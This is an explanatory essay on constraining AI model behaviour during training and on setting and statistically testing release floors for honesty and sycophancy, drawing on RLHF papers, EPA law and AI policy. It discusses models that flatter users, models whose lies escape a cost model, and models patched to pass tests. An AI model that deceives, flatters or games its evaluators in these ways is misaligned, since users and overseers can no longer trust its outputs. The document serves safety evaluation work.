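The comparison with fixed weights is a better test of the limit. Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 compare their responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF. This is reasonable evidence that an adjustable weight helps, though a fixed weight between 2 and 5 might have done better than any they tried.

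### Limits on the reward itself

A limit can also prevent training from relying too heavily on a reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that training hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually make responses worse as measured by a better one, an effect called over-optimization.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied the problem in systems that combine several reward models, each for a different aspect of quality. They found that correlation between the reward models significantly affects where each one stops being useful. Their method limits each reward to its useful range, using multipliers as weights that change during training. They report that this improved performance in evaluation. Stopping training early at one point for all tasks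 would be simpler, but *The Perfect Blend* explains that this can worsen performance because each reward model can have its own flaws.

A developer using such a limit has to know where the useful range ends. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplemented the method with a single reward model, describes one way to find that point. The researchers first trained models to maximize the reward with no penalty for drifting from their starting point, and plotted the results against the scores of a more trusted "gold" model. They then trained a model to reach the target reward while drifting as little as possible.

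This is the training counterpart of capping an honesty score at 92 because models reach higher scores by dodging questions. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a way to find the limits during a single training run, so a developer would not have to train extra models just to set them.

### Training in two stages

In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) argue against adjusting the multiplier λ during training. Estimates of a model's safety are noisy, so λ may change because of random error, and repeated training and evaluation takes a lot of computing time. They also say that Safe RLHF often produces models that are harmless but unhelpful.

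Their method, SACPO, trains a model for helpfulness first and then for safety, with λ fixed during the safety stage. They prove that, in theory, this gives the same result as training for both at once. If G is a response's safety score, the probability of the response in the final model is proportional to

> (its probability in the helpful model) × exp(λG/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If λ/β is 0.5, for example, and one response is 2 points safer than another, the safety stage multiplies its odds relative to the other response by e, or about 2.7. Training for helpfulness multiplies the probabilities in a similar way, so the order of the stages should not matter.

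Wachi and colleagues also started from Alpaca-7B and used GPT-4 as the judge. They measured helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 prompts with a high risk of unsafe answers. Several versions of SACPO did better than Safe RLHF on both measures. In some cases, the order of training mattered more than the theory predicts, and one combination of training algorithms did much worse than the others. The researchers don't know whether the method works as well on much larger models.

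A fixed λ does not change when a model breaks the limit, so the developer has to find a suitable value. Wachi and colleagues tested many values. They also tried averaging the parameters of the helpful model with those of a deliberately overcautious one, which takes less computation. With either approach, the developer still has to measure the finished models and keep one that meets the limit, much as a release rule requires.

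### When very safe answers offset unsafe ones

In the press release example, a limit of zero on average cost allowed a third of the statements to be false, because two true statements with a cost of −2 each offset one lie with a cost of 4. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although half its responses are unsafe.

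Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to meet the limit, but they used an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible response. Peng and colleagues tested the drawbacks of using an average by training a model whose average harm score was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make the model safer, because its average already met the limit.

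Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). An unsafe response keeps its positive cost, while every safe response has a cost of zero. RePO then trains on the safe responses in each batch only for helpfulness, and on the unsafe ones for a mixture of helpfulness and safety. The multiplier rises whenever the batch contains an unsafe response and never falls, although the researchers cap it.

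In the press release example, the true statement would score 3 whatever the value of λ, and the false one would score 8 − 4λ. Training would favor the true statement once λ passed 1.25. Because λ can't fall, later honest statements would not make the false one score higher again.

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on Alpaca-7B:

| Training | Average cost | Safe responses (cost model) | Safe responses (GPT-4) | Change in helpfulness score |
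|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |

All three trained models easily meet the limit of zero on average cost, but the cost model still rates 19% of SACPO's responses as unsafe. RePO does best on every measure. It was also the safest on a smaller model, Llama3.2-3B, where the cost model rated 91.5% of its responses as safe, compared with 76.7% for Safe RLHF. SACPO gained more helpfulness on that model, but its average cost was 4.12, well above the limit.

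RePO's goal is stricter than most release floors, because only a model with no unsafe responses would fully meet it. To express an honesty floor of 85 as a training limit, a developer could give each lie a penalty of 1 and every other response a penalty of 0. The average penalty would then be the dishonesty rate, and the limit would be 0.15. An unusually honest answer would offset lies no more than any other honest answer, because both would have a penalty of 0.

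This simple cost treats a lie about a medication dose the same as a lie about a film, and it gives training less information than a graded score would. Dai and colleagues found that using a safety classifier's scores as the cost was much less effective than their cost model. A developer might therefore train with graded costs and check the rate separately.

A floor for a single domain, such as relationship advice, would need its own training limit and its own multiplier.

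*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two ways other researchers have changed the average limit. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the model is safe, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of only their average.

### Applying limits while the model writes

A developer can also leave the trained model unchanged and apply limits as the model generates text. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents one such method, SITAlign. The paper takes the term "satisficing" from Simon, but SITAlign maximizes one score subject to minimums on the others, so it is closer to the epsilon-constraint method than to Simon's house seller.

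The paper hypothesizes that, above some threshold, a higher score on a quality such as harmlessness makes little difference to whether people find a response acceptable. To test this, the researchers had Zephyr-7B-β, a 7-billion-parameter model, respond to prompts from a safety dataset. A reward model scored the responses' harmlessness from −36 to 0, and the researchers grouped the responses into six score ranges. GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so the researchers suggested −12 as a threshold.

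This only weakly supports the hypothesis. Up to a tenth of the responses above the threshold could still be harmful, and the share of harmless responses rose with the score. The result shows that −12 is a useful cutoff for this reward model, but not that people would be indifferent to further improvement.

SITAlign chooses each token, a word or part of a word, as follows:

1. It samples ten candidate tokens from the model.
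2. For each candidate, it uses a baseline model to complete the response and has the reward models score the result. This estimates how helpful and harmless the full answer would be if it continued with that token.
3. It calculates a multiplier for each minimum. An exact calculation would take too long, so it uses an approximation.
4. It raises the probability of candidates with high combined scores, picks one, and starts again with the next token.

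The limit applies to the expected score of the response in progress, so a very safe answer to one user can't offset an unsafe answer to another, which an average limit in training allows. The developer can also change a minimum without retraining the model. But the method needs at least ten trial completions for every token of the response, and because the multipliers are approximate, it doesn't guarantee that every response meets the minimums.

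The researchers ran three tests, each with a different 7-billion-parameter model. They maximized

- helpfulness, with a minimum for harmlessness
- helpfulness, with a minimum for humor
- the quality of summaries, with a minimum for faithfulness to the original text.

The researchers compared SITAlign with methods that follow a single reward and with multi-objective decoding (MOD), which uses a weighted combination of rewards. GPT-4 scored each method's responses against those of a baseline model, and the researchers measured how often each method won or tied. They set each minimum at the level where SITAlign would win or tie half the time on the quality that the minimum applied to.

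SITAlign beat MOD in all three tests on the quality SITAlign was maximizing. The margin was 22.3% for helpfulness in the harmlessness test and about 10% in the humor test. MOD did better on the constrained qualities, including harmlessness. These results are roughly as expected, since SITAlign maximizes helpfulness once harmlessness reaches the minimum. A larger weight on helpfulness in MOD might have closed much of the gap.

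In a further test, the researchers raised the minimum for harmlessness. Helpfulness fell, while harmlessness rose slightly and then leveled off. They conclude that reaching a threshold is enough. Another explanation is that higher reward model scores no longer corresponded to safer answers, in which case a better reward model might show further gains.

The method relies on a reward model to determine whether a response meets the minimum, and on GPT-4 both to help set that minimum and to assess the results. If GPT-4 overlooks some kind of harm, the threshold and the evaluation could both miss it. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimization.

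### Designing a limit on lying or flattery

The test on summaries comes closest to measuring honesty of these experiments, but a model can summarize faithfully and still lie under pressure. To limit lying as the MASK benchmark measures it, the cost model would need both the language model's statement under pressure and its neutral answer as inputs.

Training can change both a model's answer to a neutral question and its answer to a client. If a model says the poverty rate is 11.4% when asked neutrally but tells a client it is 5%, training could remove the contradiction by making it say 5% both times. Its measured dishonesty would fall, but it would be less accurate and the client would still get the wrong figure. The developer could prevent this by rewarding accuracy on the neutral question, or by recording the neutral answers before training starts and holding them constant.

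A limit on sycophancy has a different problem, because cost models learn from people's labels and people who enjoy flattery may label it harmless. The developer would need annotators who judge whether the advice serves the user, ideally without knowing what the user hoped to hear.

### Why meeting the limit in training is not enough

A model can meet its training limit and still fail a release floor, because the cost model used in training is imperfect. The cost models in Safe RLHF's second and third rounds correctly classified about 85% of responses as safe or unsafe. In Peng and colleagues' results, the cost model rated 96% of RePO's responses as safe, while GPT-4 rated only 72% as safe. Part of that gap arises because the two evaluations used partly different prompts, and GPT-4 also rated the original model more harshly than the cost model did. But a developer that checked only the cost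 model would think the RePO model was much safer than GPT-4's ratings suggest.

Training can also make the cost model's errors more common. Suppose a model lies in 300 of 1,000 answers, and the cost model detects 86% of the lies, or 258. If training replaces all 258 with honest answers, the 42 undetected lies remain and the true rate is 4.2%. If training replaces half of the 258 with honest answers and the other half with lies that the cost model can't detect, the true rate is 17.1%. The cost model detects no lies in either case, but the second model fails a floor that permits lies in up to 15% of answers.

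Wachi and colleagues prove a limit on how unsafe a model can be when it appears to meet its safety constraint. That limit grows exponentially with the error in the estimates of reward and safety, so it guarantees little when those estimates are poor.

The training prompts may also differ from what users ask. Dai and colleagues trained on single exchanges, for example, while a user might push back several times before a model complies. The model may also change after constrained training if the developer trains it for other skills or combines it with another model.

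*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends evaluating the final system with adversarial prompts, safety tests and human judgments that were not used in training. For an honesty floor, this means testing the exact model the developer plans to release, with new questions and a judge other than the training cost model, which would miss the same lies it missed during training.

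## Setting the level of a floor

A developer has to choose a number for a floor before it can test a finished model against it. Rawls objected that people who guarantee a minimum have no principled way to pick its level, and his objection applies to a developer that chooses 85 because it sounds strict.

Suppose a developer runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Some users want to stop taking a drug they need, and a sycophantic model encourages them. The developer wants to limit how often this happens. It could base the limit on its current model's performance, the amount of harm it will tolerate, how well people do the same job, or the performance of the best models available. It could also leave the decision to experts without setting a numerical limit. All the figures for this chatbot are invented.

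### The current model's score

The simplest method is to test the current model and require the next one to do at least as well. If the current model encourages users in 6% of test conversations, the floor is a maximum rate of 6%. The developer doesn't need a theory of harm, and users don't get a worse model than the one they have.

Setting a floor at the current model's level assumes that the current model is acceptable. The model that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also too sycophantic, so a floor at its level would have let through any successor that was no more sycophantic.

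Setting the floor at the current model's score can also be stricter than it looks. Two equally sycophantic models rarely get identical scores, so a new model that is as good as the current one will fail about half the time by chance. The developer can allow a margin of, say, one percentage point, but it then has to stop small declines from adding up over several releases.

### Working back from tolerable harm

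The developer can instead decide how much harm it will accept and calculate the rate that would cause it. Suppose that

- the chatbot has 10 million conversations a day
- in 1% of them, or 100,000, a user wants to stop taking a medicine they need
- one in every 1,000 sycophantic answers to these users leads to a hospital admission
- the developer will accept at most two of these admissions a day.

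The calculation is then

> permitted rate = tolerable cases ÷ (conversations × share affected × harm per sycophantic answer)
>
> = 2 ÷ (10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001) = 2%.

At 6%, the current model would cause six admissions a day. This method at least makes the developer state how much harm its floor allows, though accepting even two admissions a day sounds callous.

The developer can count its conversations and estimate the share about medicines from a sample. The harm per answer is much harder to estimate, because the developer rarely learns what users do next. If it could be ten times higher or lower than the first guess, the permitted rate moves just as far:

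| Admissions per sycophantic answer | Permitted rate | Does the current model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | No |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2% | No |

If the share of conversations affected could also be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the range widens to between 0.1% and 40%.

A developer that considers the three estimates in the table equally likely should average the harm estimates before calculating a permitted rate. The average harm is about one admission per 270 sycophantic answers, which gives a permitted rate of 0.54%. Averaging the three permitted rates instead gives 7.4%, which would cause an expected 27 admissions a day. When the harm is averaged first, a small chance that each answer is very harmful makes the floor much stricter.

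The permitted rate also depends on traffic. If the number of conversations doubles, the permitted rate halves to 1%, although the model has not changed. Aviation avoids this by limiting accidents per hour flown. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the US limit as less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. A limit of two admissions per 10 million conversations would similarly keep the chatbot's permitted rate at 2%, but total admissions would then grow with use.

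These are all rates in real use. A test that concentrates on difficult conversations will usually show a higher rate. If the test triples the rate, a model that is sycophantic 2% of the time in use will score 6%, so a developer that wants a limit of 2% in use has to set the test floor at 6%.

### Pairing the floor with a safeguard

Campos and colleagues propose a general version of the harm-based method for severe risks such as cyberattacks:

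1. The developer sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and severity of harm over a period of time.
2. It describes, step by step, how a model could cause that harm, and estimates the probability of each step.
3. It picks a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger such as a score on a hacking test, and sets a threshold for it.
4. It calculates how well its safeguards must work once the model crosses that threshold. It measures this with a key control indicator.

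Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. If the developer can't make its safeguards work well enough, it has to stop development until it can. In the paper's fictional example, a model that solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

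For the medicines chatbot, the risk indicator could be the model's sycophancy rate, and the control indicator could be the share of sycophantic answers that a separate filter catches before users see them. If the model's rate is 4%, the filter must catch half of the sycophantic answers to stay within two admissions a day. It must catch two-thirds at 6% and 80% at 10%. Unlike usefulness, the filter makes up for a worse model by reducing the harm that the floor is meant to limit. The developer still has to test the filter, ideally on sycophantic answers from the model it plans to release.

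Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking test scores to real harm is still difficult. Their proposal also raises a problem for floors, because the developer divides the tolerance among capabilities as a budget, partly according to the benefits it expects from each. A developer keen to offer health advice could give medicines a larger share and so a looser floor. Usefulness would then offset sycophancy when the developer set the floor, even though it could no longer do so when the developer compared models.

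### Human performance

A developer can also give the same task to people and use their rate as the floor. If pharmacists go along with 3% of customers' bad plans, the floor for the chatbot would be 3%.

This assumes that the developer has picked the right people. A model with a rate of 10% is worse than the pharmacist some users would otherwise ask, but it could be better than a friend, who might encourage them 20% of the time. The developer also has to find the human standard acceptable. To get a comparable figure for lying, it might ask press officers to respond to the pressure prompts in MASK, the honesty benchmark. But if experienced press officers would write the false statement, their rate is a poor target.

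A model may have the same average error rate as pharmacists but distribute its errors differently. Pharmacists make different mistakes from one another, so a customer who asks a second one may get better advice. If a model is wrong about a particular drug, it may mislead nearly everyone who asks about it, and asking again may not help. A developer that sets a floor at the human error rate should also check whether the model's errors are concentrated on a few drugs.

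Some safety policies use human performance to mark the point where an ability becomes dangerous and the developer needs stronger safeguards, rather than as a standard of good conduct for the model to reach. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organization that evaluates AI models, puts a model in a higher-risk tier if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours.

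### The best existing models

One advantage of basing a floor on the best existing models is that someone has already reached it. US law uses this approach for hazardous air pollutants. Before 1990, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) based its standards on health, but it was often unclear which pollutants were dangerous. *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992) reports that the agency issued standards for only seven substances in two decades. Congress then told the EPA to start from what the cleanest plants were already achieving.

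Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 7412*, the standard for a category with at least 30 existing plants must be at least as strict as the average emission limit achieved by the best-performing 12%. In a smaller category, the EPA uses the average of the best five. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant.

In *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how the EPA sets emission limits in two steps. The EPA first sets a floor for each pollutant and category. It then decides whether stricter limits are achievable, and it considers cost only at this second step. This resembles the floor-and-weights rule, because a plant can't escape the floor by showing that compliance is expensive, but expense counts in deciding whether to go beyond it. In an earlier ruling, *National Lime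 Ass'n v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the court found the word "floor" confusing, since the EPA's floors are maximum levels of emissions. A floor on a model's sycophancy rate is also a maximum.

Suppose there are 20 comparable chatbots, and the five least sycophantic encourage users to stop needed medicines in 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6% of test conversations. Under the rule for small categories, the floor would be the average of these rates, 4%. The developer's current model, at 6%, would fail even though it is among the best five.

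Regulators can nominally follow this method and still set a looser floor. *The DC Circuit Court of Appeals Examines the MACT Floor* (Friedland, 2002) explains how the EPA set the standards challenged in the *Cement Kiln* case. The agency identified the pollution controls that the best plants used, then set the floor at the emissions of the worst plant with those controls. It argued that emissions vary and that this was the lowest level all of these plants could consistently achieve. The court rejected the approach because the law bases the floor on what the best performers achieve. In the chatbot example, if the best five models all used the same training method, and the worst model trained that way had a rate of 15%, the EPA's approach would move the floor from 4% to 15%.

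The EPA was right that results vary, though. The five best scores out of 20 probably include some luck, so a developer should test those models again before using their average score.

A more serious problem is that the best models may not be good enough. If one in 1,000 sycophantic answers leads to a hospital admission, a model that gives such answers 4% of the time in use causes four admissions a day, twice what the developer will tolerate. The Clean Air Act adds a later check based on harm. If the first standards for a cancer-causing pollutant still leave the most exposed person with an extra lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, the EPA must set further standards, generally within eight years. An AI developer can calculate one limit from the best models and another from harm before release, then use the stricter one. If no model meets it, the developer could stop the chatbot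 from advising on medicines until one does.

The best scores can also come from models that refuse to answer. A chatbot that refuses to discuss medicines has a sycophancy rate of zero, and including it in the comparison could make the floor too strict for useful models to meet. The developer should compare only models that answer a similar share of the questions, much as the EPA compares plants within a category.

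### Expert judgment without a number

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve AI companies' policies on severe risks. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, and most describe these in words. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks, for example, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. Magic and xAI rely more on numbers, and xAI has also set a limit on lying of one answer in two. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing.

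This argument is fair when the risk is new, and experts can notice things that a test misses. A doctor reading the chatbot's answers might see that they mention the danger of stopping a drug but bury the warning under praise for the user's independence. But the method assumes that experts will apply the same standard next time and that managers will listen to them, which OpenAI's managers failed to do in April 2025. Without a written standard, outsiders can't tell whether a company has ignored its experts or the experts have become more lenient.

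A developer can reduce this problem by having the experts choose, in advance, a set of answers that no released model may give. Experts can also supply estimates the developer lacks. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying them to find out, for instance, which hacking tasks a model would have to perform to give a criminal group a 10-percentage-point better chance of getting malware into a large company. Doctors could estimate how often bad advice about stopping a medicine puts someone in hospital. Their estimates might differ by a factor of ten, but the developer could see how much the disagreement mattered.

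### What the EU requires

The European Union makes developers justify the level they choose but does not choose it for them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from these models' advanced capabilities. A developer that signs it must

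- define measurable risk tiers, or in some cases other criteria, for each systemic risk
- explain how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that decision
- include a safety margin
- proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and otherwise take steps such as withholding or restricting the model, improving its safeguards and assessing it again.

The safety margin has to allow for changes after the assessment, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. The code does not specify how large the margin should be. Suppose the medicines chatbot is allowed a sycophancy rate of at most 2% in use, and past tests measured rates as low as four-fifths of the true ones. The developer should then set the test floor at 1.6%, because a model that scores 1.6% could have a true rate of 2%.

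The code permits qualitative estimates of risk, such as "moderate" or "critical", so a developer can comply without stating a tolerable amount of harm in numbers. The code also may not cover ordinary flattery. Its examples include risks to public mental health, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and less capable models can flatter too. METR's template for the code leaves each developer to define the risk tier for harmful manipulation.

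### Who should set the level?

Campos and colleagues argue that in principle regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, as they do in aviation. This would give the people who bear the risk some say in it. Until that happens, they recommend that developers state their own tolerance publicly and consult others about it. California's Senate Bill 53 also leaves the choice to developers. It requires large developers to publish how they define their thresholds for catastrophic risk but does not set those thresholds.

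US state officials have put pressure on companies over sycophancy without naming a level either. On 9 December 2025, a group of Attorneys General (2025) wrote to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and ten other addressees about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", after reports that linked chatbots to deaths and other serious harm. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) gives the size of the group. They made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. Several concern what happens before a release. Companies should

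- run "reasonable and appropriate" safety tests to ensure that models do not produce potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs
- let independent third parties evaluate systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval
- commit publicly to releasing safety test results, including those on sycophancy, before a rollout
- keep decisions about safety separate from efforts to increase revenue.

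The letter sets no permitted rate of harmful outputs. Read literally, its demand about testing allows none. The letter defines a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, and no current model avoids those completely. The word "reasonable" leaves room for some failures, but a company can't tell from the letter whether 2% or 10% would be reasonable. The attorneys general warned that the companies may already be breaking state laws, so a court might eventually have to decide what rate is reasonable, probably after someone has been hurt.

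Everyone who could set the floor has a weakness. Developers have the best data but profit from a lax floor. Governments have the authority but can be slow, as the EPA was in issuing seven standards in two decades. Outside evaluators have less to gain from a launch, though they may depend on the developer for access or payment. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts and found that 62% to 87% agreed with independent audits before deployment, depending on the risk. That supports letting outsiders check a model, but it doesn't show that they should decide how much harm the public has to accept.

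Different parties could handle different parts of the harm-based calculation. A government could set the tolerable number of hospital admissions, since that is a judgment about what the public should bear. The developer would supply the number of conversations and the share of them about medicines, which only it can count, and let an auditor check both figures. Doctors and outside researchers would estimate the harm per sycophantic answer, and an independent evaluator would convert the permitted rate into a test score. A developer that wanted a looser floor would then have to show that one of these figures was wrong.

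## Testing whether a model meets the floor

Suppose a developer permits a sycophancy rate of at most 5% and tests a new model on 1,000 prompts. The model gives sycophantic answers to 42 of them, a rate of 4.2%, which is under the limit. But the count depends partly on which prompts the developer used, and another 1,000 of the same kind might have produced 36 sycophantic answers, or 49. The floor applies to the model's true rate over all prompts of this kind, and the developer can only estimate that rate.

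### How many prompts are enough

The standard error measures how far a test score typically falls from the true rate:

> standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of prompts)

If a model scores 4.2% on 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.63 percentage points. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the score gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 5.2%. A bound calculated this way falls below the true rate only about one time in twenty. Since 5.2% is above the maximum rate the floor allows, the developer has not shown that the model complies. If the model scores 4.2% on 5,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.28 points and the upper bound to about 4.7%, which is low enough to show compliance.

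The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Suppose the 5,000 prompts are 1,000 scenarios, each worded in five ways, and the model responds the same way to all five versions. The developer then has only 1,000 independent results, and the upper bound is 5.2% again. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error on popular tests. If the standard error triples, 1,000 prompts provide about as much evidence as 111 independent ones.

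Developers may often get this wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the developer's standard error for 5,000 prompts were 40% too small, the correct upper bound would be just under 5.0%. At 60% too small, it would be 5.4% and the model would no longer pass. To correct for this, the paper estimates the error by resampling whole questions, with all their rewordings, instead of single prompts.

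### Who has to prove what

A score of 4.2% on 1,000 prompts has a lower bound of about 3.2% and an upper bound of about 5.2%, so the true rate could be on either side of the 5% floor. Whether the developer releases the model then depends on the burden of proof. If it releases models only when the test shows compliance, the upper bound must be below 5%, so it blocks this model. If it blocks models only when the test shows a breach, the lower bound must be above 5%, so it releases this one.

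| Prompts | Highest score that shows compliance | Lowest score that shows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | about 3.9% | about 6.2% |
| 5,000 | about 4.5% | about 5.5% |

(The first row uses an exact calculation, because the formula is unreliable for small counts.)

If the developer releases a model unless the test shows a breach, it can make release more likely by testing less. Under this rule, it would release a model that scores 9% on 100 prompts. If the developer instead has to show compliance, it has a reason to test more, because compliance is harder to show with a small test.

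In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the stricter burden of proof to certify language models. They assume that a model's failure rate is at or above the permitted level, and certify the model only if the evidence is strong enough to reject this assumption. They fix the chance of certifying an unreliable model at a chosen level, such as 5%, and then try to reduce the chance of failing to certify a reliable one.

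The chance of wrongly blocking a compliant model can be large. A model with a true rate of 4.2% would fail to show compliance about two times in three on a test of 1,000 prompts, and about one time in seven on 5,000. A model with a true rate of 3% would pass about 95% of the time on 1,000 prompts. A developer can therefore avoid most wrongful blocks by running a bigger test or training a model whose rate is well below the limit.

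The stricter burden suits floors because the developer can usually keep offering the current model. Wrongly blocking a new model makes users wait longer for an improvement, while wrongly releasing one exposes them to the behavior the floor was meant to prevent. This argument fails when the current model is worse than the new one. If the current model's true rate of sycophancy is 6%, blocking a new model whose rate is probably 4.2% leaves users with more sycophancy, so the developer should at least run a larger test quickly.

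The developer should decide in advance how large the test may become. Suppose a model's true rate is exactly 5%, and the developer keeps testing it on fresh sets of 1,000 prompts until it passes. The model has a 5% chance of passing each time, so it has a 23% chance of passing within five attempts. Pooling all the prompts doesn't fully solve this if the developer still stops at the first favorable result. The developer needs either a fixed number of prompts or a sequential test, which sets stricter cutoffs to account for checking the results repeatedly.

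### Comparing a new model with the current one

When a floor is based on the current model's score, the developer needs a non-inferiority test to check whether any decline from this baseline is smaller than a stated margin. The test assumes that the new model is worse by at least the margin, and the developer has to produce evidence against that assumption.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point, the current model's sycophancy rate is 4.0% and the new model's is 4.3%. If the developer tested each model on its own set of 5,000 prompts, the upper bound on the increase is 0.96 points, so the new model passes. With 1,000 prompts each, the bound is 1.8 points, so the new model fails.

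The developer can measure the increase much more precisely by giving both models the same prompts. Suppose both are sycophantic on 35 of the same 1,000 prompts, the current model alone on another 5, and the new model alone on another 8. The rates are still 4.0% and 4.3%, but the models differ on only 13 prompts, so the upper bound on the increase falls to 0.9 percentage points and 1,000 prompts are enough.

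Finding no statistically significant difference between two models does not establish non-inferiority. If a developer tested each model on 100 prompts and the rate rose from 4% to 9%, the increase would be alarming, but the test would be too small to rule out chance at the usual 5% significance level. Rankings can also rest on differences that could be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, reanalyzed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

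Non-inferiority also permits a small real decline, and such declines can add up across releases.

### Several floors at once

Each extra floor makes it more likely that a developer will wrongly block a model that meets every floor. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly failing such a model, the developer blocks it about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The figure is lower if the same models tend to do well or badly on several tests.

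The standard of evidence for each floor can stay the same however many floors there are. A model that breaches one floor can be released only if the test for that floor errs, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Demanding stronger evidence from each test, as is common when there are several, would only block more models that meet every floor. To block fewer of them, the developer should make each test larger. With 2,000 prompts per test instead of 1,000, a model with a true rate of 3% on each behavior would fail at least one of ten floors about 1% of the time.

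Schultzberg and colleagues worked out the general version of this for Spotify, whose full decision rule recommends a release only if

- at least one success metric, something the team hoped to improve, is significantly better
- every guardrail metric, such as podcast listening, passes a non-inferiority test
- no metric is significantly worse
- no check on the quality of the experiment fails, such as whether each version went to the intended share of users.

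The third condition, the test for deterioration, can stop a release that passes the guardrail. For example, a large enough sample could detect a real drop in podcast listening that is small enough to fall within the tolerance.

Success metrics and guardrails need different statistical corrections. Improvement on one success metric is enough to justify a release, so a team with five has five chances of a lucky result, and Schultzberg and colleagues divide the permitted false-positive rate by five. Guardrails all have to pass, so adding more doesn't raise the chance of a wrongful release, and the false-positive rate stays as it is. But it does raise the chance of wrongly blocking a harmless version. If ten independent guardrails each have an 80% chance of passing when the new version does no harm, all ten pass less than 11% of the time.

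With ten guardrails, the rule requires each test to have about a 98.2% chance of detecting what it is designed to detect, known as its power, to keep an 80% chance of approving a good change. The required power rises to about 98.6% if the checks for deterioration and quality have a combined false-alarm rate of 5%. Raising a test's power from 80% to 98.2% takes more than twice as many observations. Adding a floor therefore increases the number of observations needed, even for a model that meets it.

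### Training toward the test

These calculations only account for random error. If the test measures the wrong thing, even a precise result from five million prompts will be wrong.

A developer can lower a score without changing the behavior much. Suppose a model flatters people about their business plans and their poems, but the test covers only business plans. If engineers train the model on similar plans, its score might fall from 6% to 3% while it still flatters people about their poems as much as before.

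Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted in the AI news publication Transformer, suspects something similar of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. Several kinds of misbehavior were common in GPT-5.6 and almost absent in Astra. Greenblatt took this as a sign that OpenAI had patched particular problems without fixing their cause. The scores can't show whether he is right, because fixing the cause would also bring them close to zero. Results on new questions about subjects the training didn't cover would be better evidence. A developer should therefore keep the questions for a floor away from the people who train the model, and replace the questions regularly.

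### Judges that make mistakes

Feng and colleagues also show how to allow for a judge model's errors. People first label a sample of answers, which gives the judge's detection rate (the share of bad answers it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of good answers it flags). The developer then converts the floor into a limit on what the judge reports:

> limit on the judge's rate = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × permitted rate

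Suppose the floor allows at most 5% of a model's answers to be sycophantic. If the judge flags 80% of sycophantic answers and 3% of the others, the model can have at most 6.85% of its answers flagged. If the judge instead flags 60% of sycophantic answers and none of the others, the limit is 3%. With this second judge, if 4.2% of a model's answers are flagged, its true sycophancy rate is 7%, so it fails.

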